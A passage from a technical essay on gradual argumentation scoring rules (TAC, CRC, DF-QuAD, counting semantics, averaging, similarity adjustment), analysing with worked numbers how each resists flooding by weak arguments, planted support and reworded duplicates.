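With no supporters, this gives the lower of *b* and 1 − *A*, the same result as the older rule for arguments whose sources differ in trustworthiness. TAC adds a matching rule for support.

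Under TAC, a hundred weak supporters leave a claim with a base score of 0.5 at exactly 0.5, and so do a hundred weak attackers. But many reasonable arguments have no effect either. If the claim has a supporter of strength 0.8 and an attacker of strength 0.4, the aggregate is 0.4. That is below the base score, so the claim stays at 0.5 although its supporter is twice as strong as its attacker. Potyka and Booth proved that a claim's strength under TAC cannot exceed the higher of its own base score and the highest base score among the arguments that directly or indirectly attack or support it. In the truth discovery example, every source starts at 0.5, so no claim can exceed 0.5, however many sources agree on it. An application that accepts only claims above 0.6 would have to reject them all. Potyka and Booth concede that TAC may be more conservative than one wants.

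### Relative conservativeness and the case of DF-QuAD

Their weaker property, relative conservativeness, limits the share of the remaining distance that a claim can cover. A rule is relatively conservative if there is a function *f* such that, on every graph,

*b* − *f*(*A*) × *b* ≤ strength ≤ *b* + *f*(*S*) × (1 − *b*)

The function must be strictly increasing, with *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(1) = 1. The simplest choice is *f*(*x*) = *x*. Supporters of strength 0.05 can then move a claim at most 5% of the way to 1, for example from 0.5 to 0.525, and only an argument of strength 1 can move a claim all the way to 0 or 1.

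However, the definition also allows much steeper functions. With *f*(*x*) = *x*^0.01, a rule could let supporters of strength 0.05 cover 97% of the distance and still be relatively conservative. A designer therefore can't tell much from the label alone about how well a rule resists flooding, and needs to know which *f* it comes with.

DF-QuAD is not relatively conservative under any choice of *f*, although Potyka and Booth state that it is. A claim with base score 0 and two supporters of strength 0.5 gets 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 under DF-QuAD, but *f*(*x*) = *x* allows at most 0.5. A steeper *f* with *f*(0.5) = 0.8 would allow this result, but a third supporter raises the claim to 0.875, and *n* supporters raise it to 1 − 0.5^*n*. This approaches 1 as *n* grows, so *f*(0.5) would have to be 1, which is impossible because *f* is strictly increasing and reaches 1 only at *x* = 1.

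The same reasoning applies to weak supporters. If *f*(0.05) were as high as 0.99, ninety supporters of strength 0.05 would exceed the limit. It also applies to any base score below 1, because DF-QuAD with linear influence covers the same share of the distance to 1 wherever the claim starts.

The small error in the proof is the assumption that DF-QuAD's aggregate can never exceed the strength of the strongest supporter. Potyka and Booth's results about their own two rules do not depend on this assumption. The error matters mainly to someone who uses their comparison of scoring rules to choose DF-QuAD for its protection against floods. Top aggregation with linear influence, which they describe as very similar to DF-QuAD, does have the property, with *f*(*x*) = *x*.

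### CRC limits the gain but not the cancellation

Potyka and Booth's other new rule, CRC, is meant to be open-minded and relatively conservative at once. It uses linear influence and an aggregation function that takes both the number and the quality of arguments into account. Let λ be the supporters' share of the total strength on both sides:

λ = sum of supporters' strengths / (sum of supporters' strengths + sum of attackers' strengths)

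aggregate = λ × *S* − (1 − λ) × *A*

The aggregate always lies between −*A* and *S*. The strongest arguments set this range, and the sums determine where in it the aggregate falls. If nothing attacks the claim, λ is 1 and the aggregate equals *S*. A hundred weak supporters then raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.525, just as one would. In the influenza example, ten laboratory results lower the diagnosis to 0.141, and more would take it towards 0, so CRC also has the open-mindedness that DF-QuAD and top aggregation lack.

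*Aggregative Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Munro, Bloch and Lesot, 2026) uses a small graph to show how differently the rules weigh quality. A claim with base score 0.5 has supporters of strength 0.8 and 0.2 and attackers of strength 0.9 and 0.1. Each side's strengths add up to 1, so quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule leave the claim at 0.5. DF-QuAD favours the side with the strongest argument, here the attackers, and gives about 0.47. Top aggregation with linear influence gives 0.45, and CRC gives 0.475.

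Flooding becomes a problem for CRC once the claim has an attacker. The table gives the claim's strength when it has one attacker of strength 0.8 and a flooder adds supporters of strength 0.05.

| Weak supporters | Top aggregation, linear influence | TAC | CRC | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.320 |
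| 16 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.380 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.466 | 0.597 | 0.973 |
| 256 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.997 |
| Limit as the number grows | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.525 | 0.600 | 1.000 |

Under CRC, the flood of weak supporters can never raise the claim above 0.525, but fifteen of them undo half the damage that the strong attacker did, and 256 undo all of it. Likewise, a hundred weak attackers lower a claim with one strong supporter from 0.9 to 0.534.

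The number 256 follows from the formula. The two sides balance when λ × *S* equals (1 − λ) × *A*, in other words when each side's total strength multiplied by its strongest argument gives the same product. For *n* supporters of strength ε against one attacker of strength *d*, this means *n*ε² = *d*², so

*n* = (*d*/ε)²

This is the exchange rate of Doder and colleagues' family at α = 2.

None of this violates relative conservativeness, because the property measures how far a claim's score is from its base score. A claim that has fallen from a base score of 0.5 to 0.1 can climb back to 0.5, where that distance is zero. A property that excluded such recoveries would have to limit how much adding a group of weak arguments can change the score from its previous value. Top aggregation with linear influence satisfies this stronger condition. Adding any number of supporters of strength 0.05 can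 raise *S* − *A* by at most 0.05, and the claim's score by no more than that.

A flooder who also has one decent argument does much better under CRC. The strongest supporter sets the upper limit, and the weak supporters increase λ, which brings the claim closer to that limit. With one supporter of strength 0.4, the flooder needs only 24 weak ones to cancel the attacker of 0.8, instead of 256. If the debate is evenly matched, with one argument of strength 0.8 on each side, the claim starts at 0.5 and a hundred weak supporters raise it to 0.803. The same flood gives 0.981 under quadratic energy, 0.599 under DF-QuAD and 0.5 under top aggregation, so CRC resists flooding less well than DF-QuAD here. Eleven weak supporters are enough to raise the claim above a threshold of 0.6 under CRC, which no number of them can do under DF-QuAD.

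Making a rule both absolutely conservative and open-minded doesn't solve the problem either. Potyka and Booth mention that pairing CRC's aggregation function with TAC's influence function would give such a rule. Under that rule, an attacker of strength 0.8 lowers the claim from 0.5 to 0.2, but adding nine weak supporters brings the claim back to 0.5. TAC's influence function changes the base score only when the aggregate is large, and the supporters dilute the attack enough to make the aggregate too small.

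CRC also rewards corroboration less than you might expect from its use of sums. With no attackers, a hundred supporters of strength 0.60 count for less than one of 0.61, as under top aggregation. With attackers, additional supporters help offset the attacks, but they can never raise the aggregate above the strength of the strongest supporter.

### Why the strengths alone are not enough

These rules fail in different places, and one might hope that a cleverer formula would succeed everywhere. A comparison of two claims gives a reason to doubt it. Both start at 0.5, and both have a hundred supporters of strength 0.05 and no attackers. For one claim, the supporters are small signs reported by a hundred people who have never met. For the other, a debater asked a language model for a hundred minor points, most of which rest on the same questionable assumption. The argument then has four premises:

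1. A scoring rule computes a claim's strength only from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.
2. Genuine corroboration and a flood can consist of arguments with the same strengths, as in these two claims.
3. The independent signs together deserve much more weight than one of them, so the corroborated claim should end up well above 0.525.
4. The debater's points together deserve little more weight than one of them, so the flooded claim should stay close to 0.525.

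The first two premises imply that the claims must receive the same score, but the other two imply that their scores must differ. So no rule of this kind can handle both cases correctly.

Scoring rules are usually required to use only these numbers. Munro and colleagues list this requirement as "equivalence" among the twelve principles that Amgoud and Ben-Naim proposed for scoring rules. All the rules discussed so far satisfy it. Munro and colleagues go beyond the usual two steps by combining the attackers into one number and the supporters into another before bringing in the base score. This lets a designer treat the two sides differently. They tested 515 such rules on an example. The approach gives a designer many more formulas to choose from, but each would still give both claims the same score.

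Probability theory supports the premise that corroboration deserves extra weight. Under the MLP-based rule, a weak argument multiplies the odds of the claim by about 1.05, which is roughly what a witness who is right 51% of the time would contribute. If that rating is accurate and the arguments are independent, multiplying the factors is correct, and a hundred such arguments justify near-certainty. The counting rules therefore give a sensible answer when these conditions hold, but a flood exploits the fact that nobody checked whether they do.

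If a debater produces a hundred points that are true, separate and correctly rated, and they are a fair sample of the evidence, the claim deserves to rise, even if the debater's only motive was to win. It should rise less if the points overlap, if their ratings are too generous, or if the debater chose only points that support the claim. This selection can mislead even when every point is true and none overlap. Suppose two hundred people each answer a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. About a hundred will say yes. If only those hundred appear in the debate, the scoring rule counts a hundred independent supporters, though together their answers provide no evidence.

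The easiest premise to attack is that corroboration and floods can consist of arguments with the same strengths. A designer could reply that floods consist of weak arguments and that the corroboration worth rewarding consists of stronger ones. A rule that ignored every argument below 0.3 and added up the rest would give full credit to a hundred supporters of strength 0.60 and none to a hundred of strength 0.05. A gentler rule would count the strongest supporter in full, the next at half its strength, the next at a quarter, and so on. A hundred supporters of strength 0.60 would then contribute almost 1.2, compared with 0.61 for a single supporter of that strength, while a hundred of strength 0.05 would contribute less than 0.1. So a rule can avoid the worst result of top aggregation and still resist a flood of very weak arguments.

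Both versions undervalue a strong case made up of many small pieces of evidence, which is the situation that worried Irving and colleagues. A cut-off also makes small differences in rating decisive, since an argument rated 0.31 counts and one rated 0.29 does not. Nor does it prevent repetition. A debater with one argument of strength 0.60 can word it in a hundred different ways, and a rater who sees each wording separately may well give them all 0.60, the same ratings that a hundred independent arguments of that strength would get. Rewordings can pass even a high cut-off, so a rule that rewards corroboration among strong arguments will also reward repeating one of them.

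### What other information would help

A rule needs information beyond the strengths to treat the two claims differently. A measure of how similar the arguments are would help with rewordings and, if it is good enough, with points that share an assumption. Knowing the source of each argument would also help, because a hundred supporting arguments from one debater are more likely to overlap than a hundred from strangers. A program could then limit the total weight of each source. In a truth discovery graph, a source can also lose credibility when more trustworthy sources contradict it, which lowers the weight of everything else it said. Both methods require reliable identities, because a debater who can open a hundred accounts can present a flood as a hundred sources.

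Argument strengths don't show how a debater obtained the arguments, and the debater has no reason to volunteer this information. An argument that took a week of laboratory work is harder to produce in large numbers than one that took a second to generate. A record of how many arguments the debater tried and discarded would expose the kind of selection in the coin-tossing example.

A different kind of remedy is to improve the base scores themselves. A rater who reliably gave worthless arguments a zero would stop a good part of many floods. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) calls the choice of base scores a critical and underexplored factor in applying scoring rules to real discussions. It tests several ways of setting base scores, using debates from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some use the quality of an argument's content, and others use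 how central the argument is in the discussion's structure. Quality looks like the safer basis against floods, since a debater may be able to make an argument more central just by adding replies to it.

*Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) notes that people often struggle to identify an exact value when asked for one, so accurate ratings are hard to get. For weak arguments, this difficulty pushes scores up, because a rating cannot go below zero. A rater whose ratings for worthless arguments are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 gives them 0.05 on average. Under a rule that adds up strengths, a hundred of them then move a claim about as far as a hundred arguments that deserve 0.05. Even perfect ratings would not be enough if the rater judged each argument separately, because each of the hundred rewordings does deserve 0.60 on its own. Only a rater who compared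 it with the others would see that it adds nothing.

In *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates*, Pireaud, David and colleagues (2026) replace the single number with several attributes for each argument. They criticise existing rules as mostly limited to one number, fixed in advance and weakly grounded in data, and they convert 600 written debates into graphs from which a program can learn a rule. Such a rule uses more than strengths, so the argument from the four premises does not apply to it. Whether it would resist flooding depends on which attributes it uses and what it learns to predict. Pireaud and colleagues aim to predict persuasion, and if audiences find long lists of weak arguments persuasive, a rule that predicts their reactions accurately will score those lists highly.

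## Does dividing by the number of arguments help?

A designer can try to stop debaters from gaining an advantage through volume by dividing a side's total by its number of arguments. This is the simplest form of normalisation, which means dividing or rescaling contributions so that their number matters less. It requires only a count, not information about who wrote the arguments or how similar they are. However, division can allow an extra attacker to help its target. The family of rules that Doder and colleagues developed avoids this by reducing the effect of numbers without dividing.

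### Averaging each side

The plainest version replaces each side's total with its average:

aggregate = average strength of the supporters − average strength of the attackers

Averaging treats a side with no arguments as zero. The difference between the two sides' averages lies between −1 and 1, so it works with linear influence. A hundred supporters of strength 0.05 have an average of 0.05 and raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.525, as one of them would alone. A flood on its own can never count for more than its strongest argument. People also sometimes seem to average arguments instead of adding them up.

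Averaging can lower a claim's score when a side adds a second good argument. One supporting argument of strength 0.8 raises the claim to 0.9. If an independent supporting argument of strength 0.6 joins it, the average falls to 0.7 and the claim to 0.85. Debaters who understand the rule will therefore submit only their best argument and withhold the rest. If both sides do this, averaging gives the same scores as top aggregation.

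An opponent can exploit the same effect. Suppose the opponent of the claim at 0.9 has only weak arguments. Using them as attacks achieves little, since a hundred attackers of strength 0.05 lower the claim only to 0.875. But the opponent can pretend to agree with the claim and post the weak arguments as support. One of them lowers the supporters' average to 0.425 and the claim to 0.713. Fifteen lower the average to

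(0.8 + 15 × 0.05) / 16 = 0.097

and the claim to 0.548. The trick also works in defence. A claim with a single attacker of strength 0.8 stands at 0.1, and if its own defender posts fifteen feeble attacks against it, it climbs to 0.452.

Accurate ratings don't prevent this. An average counts worthless arguments in its denominator too, so if a single argument has strength 0.8, planting one that everyone rates at zero still cuts the average to 0.4. A designer could leave out arguments of strength zero, but one of strength 0.001 would still almost halve the average.

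Averaging violates a principle that Munro and colleagues list as monotony and Mossakowski and Neuhaus call parent monotonicity, which says that adding a supporter must never lower a claim's strength and adding an attacker must never raise it. Averaging does satisfy a related principle, reinforcement, because making an existing supporter stronger never lowers the claim's strength. It satisfies only the second principle because an average has no neutral value, meaning a strength at which a new argument never changes the result. A sum has one, so a supporter can be added at strength zero without changing anything and then raised to its real strength. With an average, adding the supporter at strength zero can lower the claim's strength.

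Monotony is open to dispute. Munro and colleagues argue that a "stupid" argument may reasonably backfire on its own side by damaging that side's credibility. This is plausible when the side chose to make the argument, and it would give debaters a reason not to pad their case. But an argument graph doesn't record who added a supporter. Penalizing a claim for weak support makes sense only where a debate platform can ensure that only the claim's own side posts support for it. On an open forum, opponents can lower a claim's score by posting weak support for it, so the penalty falls on the side with the more determined opponents.

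A designer might instead divide the difference between the two sides' sums by the total number of arguments. This limits how far a flood can move the claim's score, but it doesn't change which side comes out ahead, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. If the threshold is 0.5, this method therefore gives no more protection than a plain sum. Sixteen weak attackers still cancel one strong supporter and return the score to 0.5. A hundred bring it to 0.479, whereas averaging each side separately would give 0.875.

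### One divisor for the whole graph

A rule can also use the same divisor for every argument in the graph. Pu, Luo and colleagues (2015) proposed such a rule, called counting semantics, in *Attacker and Defender Counting Approach for Abstract Argumentation*. It covers graphs with only attacks and has no base scores, so every argument starts at 1. For each argument, the rule counts the attackers, the attackers of those attackers, and so on. Arguments an odd number of steps away count against it, and those an even number of steps away count for it because they attack its attackers.

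A matrix does the bookkeeping. Let *A* be a square table with a row and a column for each argument, with 1 in row *i* and column *j* if argument *j* attacks argument *i*, and 0 otherwise. Let **1** be a column of ones. Then *A***1** lists how many attackers each argument has, *A*²**1** lists how many routes of two steps lead to it, and so on. The strengths are

**v** = **1** − δ(*A*/*N*)**1** + δ²(*A*/*N*)²**1** − δ³(*A*/*N*)³**1** + …

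The damping factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes distant arguments count for less than near ones. The normalisation factor *N* keeps the results between 0 and 1. Without these two factors, the numbers would explode in graphs where arguments attack each other in a circle. In a graph of only four arguments, Pu and colleagues count 3.54 × 10²⁰ different routes of a hundred steps between one pair. The whole series reduces to a simple condition on each argument:

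strength = 1 − (δ/*N*) × sum of the attackers' strengths

*N* is the largest row sum of *A*. Each row lists the attackers of one argument, so *N* is the largest number of attackers on any single argument. In the example with four arguments, two have two attackers each and none has more, so *N* is 2. With δ at 0.98, the strengths are 1, 0.89, 0.60 and 0.22. Pu, Luo and Luo (2015), in *Some Supplementaries to The Counting Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, usually choose δ between 0.90 and 0.98. No strength can fall below 1 − δ, so a small δ would leave every argument close to 1.

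This divisor does weaken a flood against the argument with the most attackers. If an argument has one unanswered attacker, and no argument in the graph has more than one attacker, *N* is 1 and the argument's strength is 0.02. Adding 99 more unanswered attackers raises the sum to 100, but it also raises *N* to 100, so the strength stays at 0.02.

They do have an effect everywhere else. Suppose a claim has two attackers that nobody answers, and no other argument has more than two. With δ at 0.98, the claim's strength is 1 − 0.49 × 2 = 0.02. Somebody then posts a remark with no link to the claim and adds a hundred attackers to that remark. *N* rises from 2 to 100, each attack in the graph loses 98% of its force, and the claim's strength jumps to 0.980, even though its own two attackers are still unanswered.

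A debater can also do this with relevant arguments. If two rival claims each have one unanswered attacker, both score 0.02. If one debater then adds ninety-nine attackers to the rival's claim, that claim stays at 0.02, but the debater's own claim rises to 0.990.

The usual rules don't allow such remote effects. Ganguly and colleagues use the fact that, under any rule with aggregation and influence steps, existing arguments keep their strengths as long as no new link points at any of them. Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues examine two principles behind this in *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024). Independence requires that two unconnected graphs don't affect each other's scores, and directionality requires that an argument's score depend only on arguments with a path to it. As far as they know, the counting semantics is the only rule in the literature that violates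 both.

Al Anaissy and colleagues also found a case where an attack raises its target's score. One argument attacks two others, and since each target has one attacker, *N* is 1 and both targets have a strength of 0.02. If one target now attacks the other, *N* becomes 2. The new attacker then has a strength of 0.51, and its target rises from 0.02 to 1 − 0.49 × (1 + 0.51) = 0.26. They divided the target's total loss between the two attacks by averaging over the orders in which the attacks could be added. By this measure, the original attack lowers the target's score by 0.85 and the new one raises it by 0.11. These figures also confirm the definition of *N*. If *N* were the largest number of arguments that any one argument attacks, it would be 2 from the start, and the target would begin at 0.51.

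Pu and colleagues proved that, under the counting semantics, an argument with all of another's attackers plus some more always ranks lower than the other. This result compares two arguments in the same graph, with the same *N*. A flooder compares the graph before and after adding arguments, and adding them may change *N*.

Dividing every attack by the same number can still change how arguments rank. This matters because Pu and colleagues state that the strengths make sense only in comparison with each other, and that most applications need only the ranking. They also remark that a graph and its separate parts can have different normalisation factors, which can lead to different rankings. For example, claim P has one attacker, which nobody answers, and claim Q has two attackers, each with two replies. If the graph contains nothing else, *N* is 2, P's strength is 0.51 and Q's is 0.980. Adding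 four attackers on an unrelated argument raises *N* to 4. P's strength becomes 0.755 and Q's 0.750, so P now ranks above Q. The order reverses because the replies to Q's attackers lose force along with every other attack, which removes much of Q's defence.

Fixing *N* in advance would stop these remote effects. But *N* must then be at least the largest number of attackers any argument might receive, or strengths could fall below zero. With *N* at 100, one unanswered objection lowers its target's strength by less than 0.01, so only a large number of objections can do serious damage. Dividing by each argument's own number of attackers also confines the effect to that argument, but this is averaging again, and it has the same problem with planted attackers.

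### Separate totals for each side

Averaging is one of many ways to turn a list of strengths into a single number, and a designer can use different ones for attack and support. Munro and colleagues tested rules they call aggregative semantics, which have one function for attacks, one for supports, and a third that merges the two totals with the claim's base score. They tried every combination of eight standard functions in these three roles, and also tested DF-QuAD, the Euler-based rule and quadratic energy.

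The next table applies the eight functions and a symmetrical sum, which the paper discusses separately, to a side's arguments. All nine return 0.8 for a single strong argument.

| Function | 100 weak arguments | One strong argument and 15 weak ones | Two arguments of strength 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.050 | 0.097 | 0.600 |
| Geometric mean | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.600 |
| Minimum | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.600 |
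| Product | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.360 |
| Łukasiewicz t-norm (sum minus the number of arguments, plus 1, but at least 0) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| Maximum | 0.050 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Algebraic sum (as in DF-QuAD) | 0.994 | 0.907 | 0.840 |
| Bounded sum (sum, but at most 1) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Symmetrical sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.692 |

The algebraic and bounded sums are vulnerable to flooding. The first five functions in the table resist it but are vulnerable to planted support, and most of them do worse against it than the arithmetic mean. Under the geometric mean, a single planted argument of strength zero reduces its whole side's score to zero. Only the maximum resists both flooding and planted support, but it gives no credit for corroboration.

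Full protection against flooding requires using the maximum. Suppose that an argument of strength zero never changes a side's total, that raising an argument's strength never lowers the total, and that any number of equally strong arguments count as much as one of them. Let *M* be the strength of the side's strongest argument. The total must be at least *M*, because one can start from that argument alone, add the others at strength zero and then raise them to their actual strengths, and neither step lowers the total. It must be at most *M*, because raising every argument to *M* would give exactly *M*. So the total is the maximum. Munro and colleagues similarly note that among t-conorms, the class that includes the algebraic and bounded sums, only the maximum is unaffected by repeating a value.

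Relaxing the last condition allows a rule that ranks arguments from strongest to weakest and gives each one half the weight of the one before it. This rule still resists a flood of weak arguments, and planted support can't lower a claim's score.

The symmetrical sum takes a different approach and does remarkably well on two of the three tests. For two strengths *x* and *y*, it is

*xy* / (1 − *x* − *y* + 2*xy*)

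The function converts each strength *x* to odds of *x* to 1 − *x* and multiplies the odds. Arguments stronger than 0.5 therefore corroborate each other and raise the total, while a flood of arguments weaker than 0.5 lowers it. Ten arguments of strength 0.60 give 0.983, as they should if they are independent, and two of strength 0.05 give less than 0.003. The function treats an argument of strength 0.05 like a witness who is wrong 95% of the time, whose support is strong evidence against the claim, but most weak arguments tell us little either way. One planted argument of strength 0.05 reduces a side's total from 0.8 to 0.174, and a second reduces it to 0.011.

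Using separate functions for attackers and supporters lets a designer protect the claim from flooding in one direction. With the maximum for attackers, the algebraic sum for supporters and linear influence, a hundred weak attackers lower the claim only from 0.5 to 0.475, while a hundred weak supporters raise it to 0.997. Munro and colleagues defend such asymmetry by citing the presumption of innocence, under which evidence of guilt should meet a higher standard than evidence of innocence. However, a flooder can switch from attack to support, as with the Euler-based rule.

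The choice of functions can also decide the verdict without any flooding. In one of the test graphs, DF-QuAD, the Euler-based rule and quadratic energy all leave the main claim's strength at about 0.5. Using the minimum for attackers and the algebraic sum for supporters, with a mean as the final step, gives 0.80, while swapping the minimum and the algebraic sum gives 0.25.

The final step can make planting even more effective. In another example from Munro and colleagues, which they connect with the presumption of innocence, a claim starts at 0.5, with one supporter of strength 0.1 and attackers of strength 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Their rule averages the attackers' strengths. While that average is below 0.5, the rule ignores the attacks and adds the support to the base score, which gives 0.6. Once the average reaches 0.5, the claim's score falls sharply. The three attackers average exactly 0.5,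 so the claim scores 0.03. If we read the claim as a suspect's innocence, a friend of the suspect can post a fourth accusation of strength 0.05. This lowers the average to 0.388, below the cut-off, and the claim's score returns to 0.6.

### A fixed weight to share out

Another proposal gives each side a fixed total weight to divide among its arguments. If the total is 1 and every argument gets an equal share, this is the same as averaging, so the interesting versions divide the weight unequally.

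Weighting arguments in proportion to their strength reduces the effect of planted support. Fifteen planted arguments of strength 0.05 lower a strong side's total from 0.8 to 0.437, compared with 0.097 under equal weights. But a hundred lower it to 0.153, and as more are added, it approaches 0.05, as it does with equal weights.

An argument's share of the weight can also depend on its position. Munro and colleagues describe a weighted average that favours the beginning and end of a debate, where arguments tend to have more impact. With four attackers, the first and last each get ten times the weight of each one between them. Attackers of strength 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, in that order, have a weighted average of 0.35. Reordered as 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9, they have a weighted average of 0.85. The plain average is 0.6 in both cases. Whoever posts last controls 45% of the side's weight, so an opponent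 needs good timing more than many arguments.

Letting debaters divide the weight themselves solves the planting problem, since they would give planted arguments no weight. It also removes any reward for flooding. But the best division puts all the weight on the strongest argument, so corroboration again adds nothing to the score. And if each account gets its own weight, a debater with ten accounts has ten times as much to assign.

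A larger budget can restore some credit for corroboration. Suppose each side has a total weight of 3 to distribute, no argument can receive more than 1, and the strongest arguments receive weight first. Each side's total is then the sum of its three highest argument strengths. With the influence function from quadratic energy, a hundred weak supporters raise the claim from 0.5 to 0.511, one supporter of strength 0.60 raises it to 0.632, and three raise it to 0.882. Planted support can't lower any of these scores. However, the fourth independent witness adds nothing, and three wordings of one good argument are enough to use up the budget.

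| Scheme | Protection | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate average for each side | A flood counts for no more than its strongest member | Opponents can plant weak support, and additional good arguments can hurt their own side |
| One average over both sides | Limits how far a flood can move the claim | Sixteen weak arguments still cancel one strong one |
| Counting semantics | Extra attackers add nothing against the most-attacked argument | Piling attackers on one argument weakens attacks everywhere else and can reverse rankings |
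| Maximum for attackers, algebraic sum for supporters | A flood of weak attacks has almost no effect | The flooder switches to support |
| Symmetrical sum | Weak arguments weaken each other, while good ones add up | One planted argument can ruin a strong side |
| Fixed weight, shares by strength | Same limit on a flood as averaging, with less damage from planting | Enough planted arguments still dilute a strong one |
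| Fixed weight, shares by position | A flood counts for no more than its strongest member | The order of the arguments can decide the result |
| Fixed weight, debater chooses the shares | Neither flooding nor planting pays | No credit for corroboration, and extra accounts bring extra weight |
| Weight of 3, at most 1 per argument | Weak arguments add at most 0.15 to a side's total, and planting has no effect | Three wordings of one good argument use up the budget |

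## Can repeated arguments be counted only once?

Schemes that divide by the number of arguments treat a hundred separate reasons the same as a hundred wordings of one reason. A more selective approach measures how much the arguments overlap and discounts only the overlap. But adding the arguments' full strengths is sometimes correct, and in those cases the discount must not lower the score.

### When adding is right

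Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no, and a witness who is right two times out of three says yes. The odds of yes are then 2 to 1. If two more such witnesses say yes, and their mistakes are independent, each doubles the odds again, bringing them to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.889. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each witness adds ln 2, or 0.693, to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The MLP-based rule does the same addition if each witness is a supporter of strength 0.693 in the graph. It cannot represent a witness who is right more than 73% of the time, because the maximum strength of an argument is 1, which multiplies the odds by only 2.718.

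Now suppose three newspapers quote the same witness. The second and third reports would have appeared whether the witness was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 2 to 1 and the probability at 0.667. But the graph again contains three supporters of strength 0.693, so the rule again returns 0.889.

Partial copying is harder to discount. Suppose a second witness repeats the first witness's answer half the time and otherwise answers independently. If the first witness says yes, the second also says yes with probability 5/6 when the true answer is yes, and 2/3 when it is no. The second yes therefore multiplies the odds by 1.25 and adds 0.223 to the log-odds, about a third of what an independent witness adds. Halving the second witness's strength to match the share of copying would discount it too little.

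### Lowering strengths before adding them

In 2018, Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues looked for scoring rules that resist people who repeat an argument under several false identities (*Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*). The simplest defence is to merge duplicates, but merging is risky when arguments are only similar. In a debate about immortality, one user argues that nobody has lived to 150, so we shouldn't expect to without dramatic medical discoveries. Another argues that everyone in history has died, so the possibility of immortality keeps shrinking. Somebody replies to the second user that a possibility close to zero is still not zero. If a program merged the first two arguments, this reply would count against both, although it doesn't clearly answer the first. A debater could exploit this by posting a flawed version of a rival's argument and then refuting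 it.

Amgoud and colleagues therefore kept similar arguments separate and reduced their combined effect, using three extensions of the h-categoriser. One ranks the attackers from strongest to weakest and counts only the part of each that is new compared with the stronger ones. In their example, a claim with base score 1 has attackers of strength 1, 0.75 and 0.33. Half of the second attacker and 9% of the third are new, so they contribute 0.375 and 0.03. The claim's strength is 1/(1 + 1.405) = 0.416, compared with 0.324 if all three attackers counted in full.

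This version compares each argument with whole groups of others, because comparing pairs can miss differences. Suppose three arguments for the same conclusion use premises 1, 2 and 3; 3, 4 and 5; and 5, 6 and 1. Another three use premises 1, 2 and 3; 1, 4 and 5; and 1, 6 and 7. In both groups, every pair of arguments shares exactly one premise. Amgoud and colleagues think the second group should weaken its target more, because it uses seven different premises and the first uses six.

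But all three arguments in the second group depend on premise 1. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that at least one argument has only true premises is 82% in the first group and 76% in the second. So counting new premises can reward a debater who rests many different-looking points on one assumption.

Amgoud and David (2020), in *An Adjustment Function For Dealing With Similarities*, turned the discount into a separate step. Their adjustment function lowers the attackers' strengths according to their similarity, and only then does aggregation add them up. Similarity is a number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For each attacker *i*:

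adjusted strength of *i* = original strength of *i* / (1 + sum, over every other attacker *j*, of similarity of *i* and *j* × adjusted strength of *j*)

This is the h-categoriser again, but the attackers now attack each other in proportion to their similarity. Each adjusted strength depends on the others, so a program has to solve for all of them together.

Their example is about somebody whose salary is high enough to rent an apartment. Three arguments attack the claim that this person can rent it: a car loan would leave too little money, the person may adopt a dog and the owner forbids pets, and the person may adopt a cat and the owner forbids pets. After allowing for relevance, the strengths are 0.72 for the loan, 0.18 for the dog and 0.12 for the cat. The similarity between dog and cat is 0.9, and between the loan and either pet it is 0.2. The adjusted strengths are

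- loan: 0.72 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.147 + 0.2 × 0.094) = 0.687
- dog: 0.18 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.687 + 0.9 × 0.094) = 0.147
- cat: 0.12 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.687 + 0.9 × 0.147) = 0.094

They add up to 0.928, so the claim, which has a base score of 1, ends with a score of 1/1.928 = 0.519. Without the adjustment, its score would be 0.495.

The correction is modest. Without the cat argument, the claim would score 0.539. The cat argument lowers that score by 0.020 with the correction, and would lower it by 0.031 without it. An argument with a similarity of 0.9 to another thus keeps almost two thirds of its effect.

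### What an adjustment function should do

Amgoud and David (2021), in *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity*, set out requirements for adjustment functions. Apart from the condition that the order in which the attackers are listed must not matter, they are:

- A lone attacker keeps its strength.
- Greater similarity never makes a group of attackers stronger.
- Raising the strength of an attacker never makes its group weaker.
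- Similarity never removes the whole effect of a group that has an attacker of positive strength.
- An attacker with nothing in common with the others keeps its strength and doesn't change theirs.

They also adapted principles for the scoring rule as a whole. For example, attackers should weaken an argument less when they are more similar to each other, and an unrelated attacker of strength zero should not weaken it at all.

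One of the functions from 2018 breaks the last requirement in the list. For each attacker, it takes every pair that includes that attacker, multiplies the pair's average strength by 1 minus half their similarity, and averages the results. Two unrelated attackers of strength 1 and 0.8 therefore each get an adjusted strength of 0.9. Amgoud and David also found that a worthless argument can strengthen an attack under this function. If attackers of strength 1 and 0.8 have a similarity of 0.5, their adjusted strengths total 1.35. Adding an unrelated attacker of strength zero raises the total to 1.575, because it lowers each attacker's average similarity to the rest.

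The 2021 paper proposes functions that satisfy all these requirements. They process the attackers in a fixed order. The first attacker keeps its full strength, and each later one loses a share of its strength equal to its highest similarity to any earlier one. In the apartment example, starting with the strongest attacker gives a total of 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.876, and the cat keeps only about a tenth of its effect.

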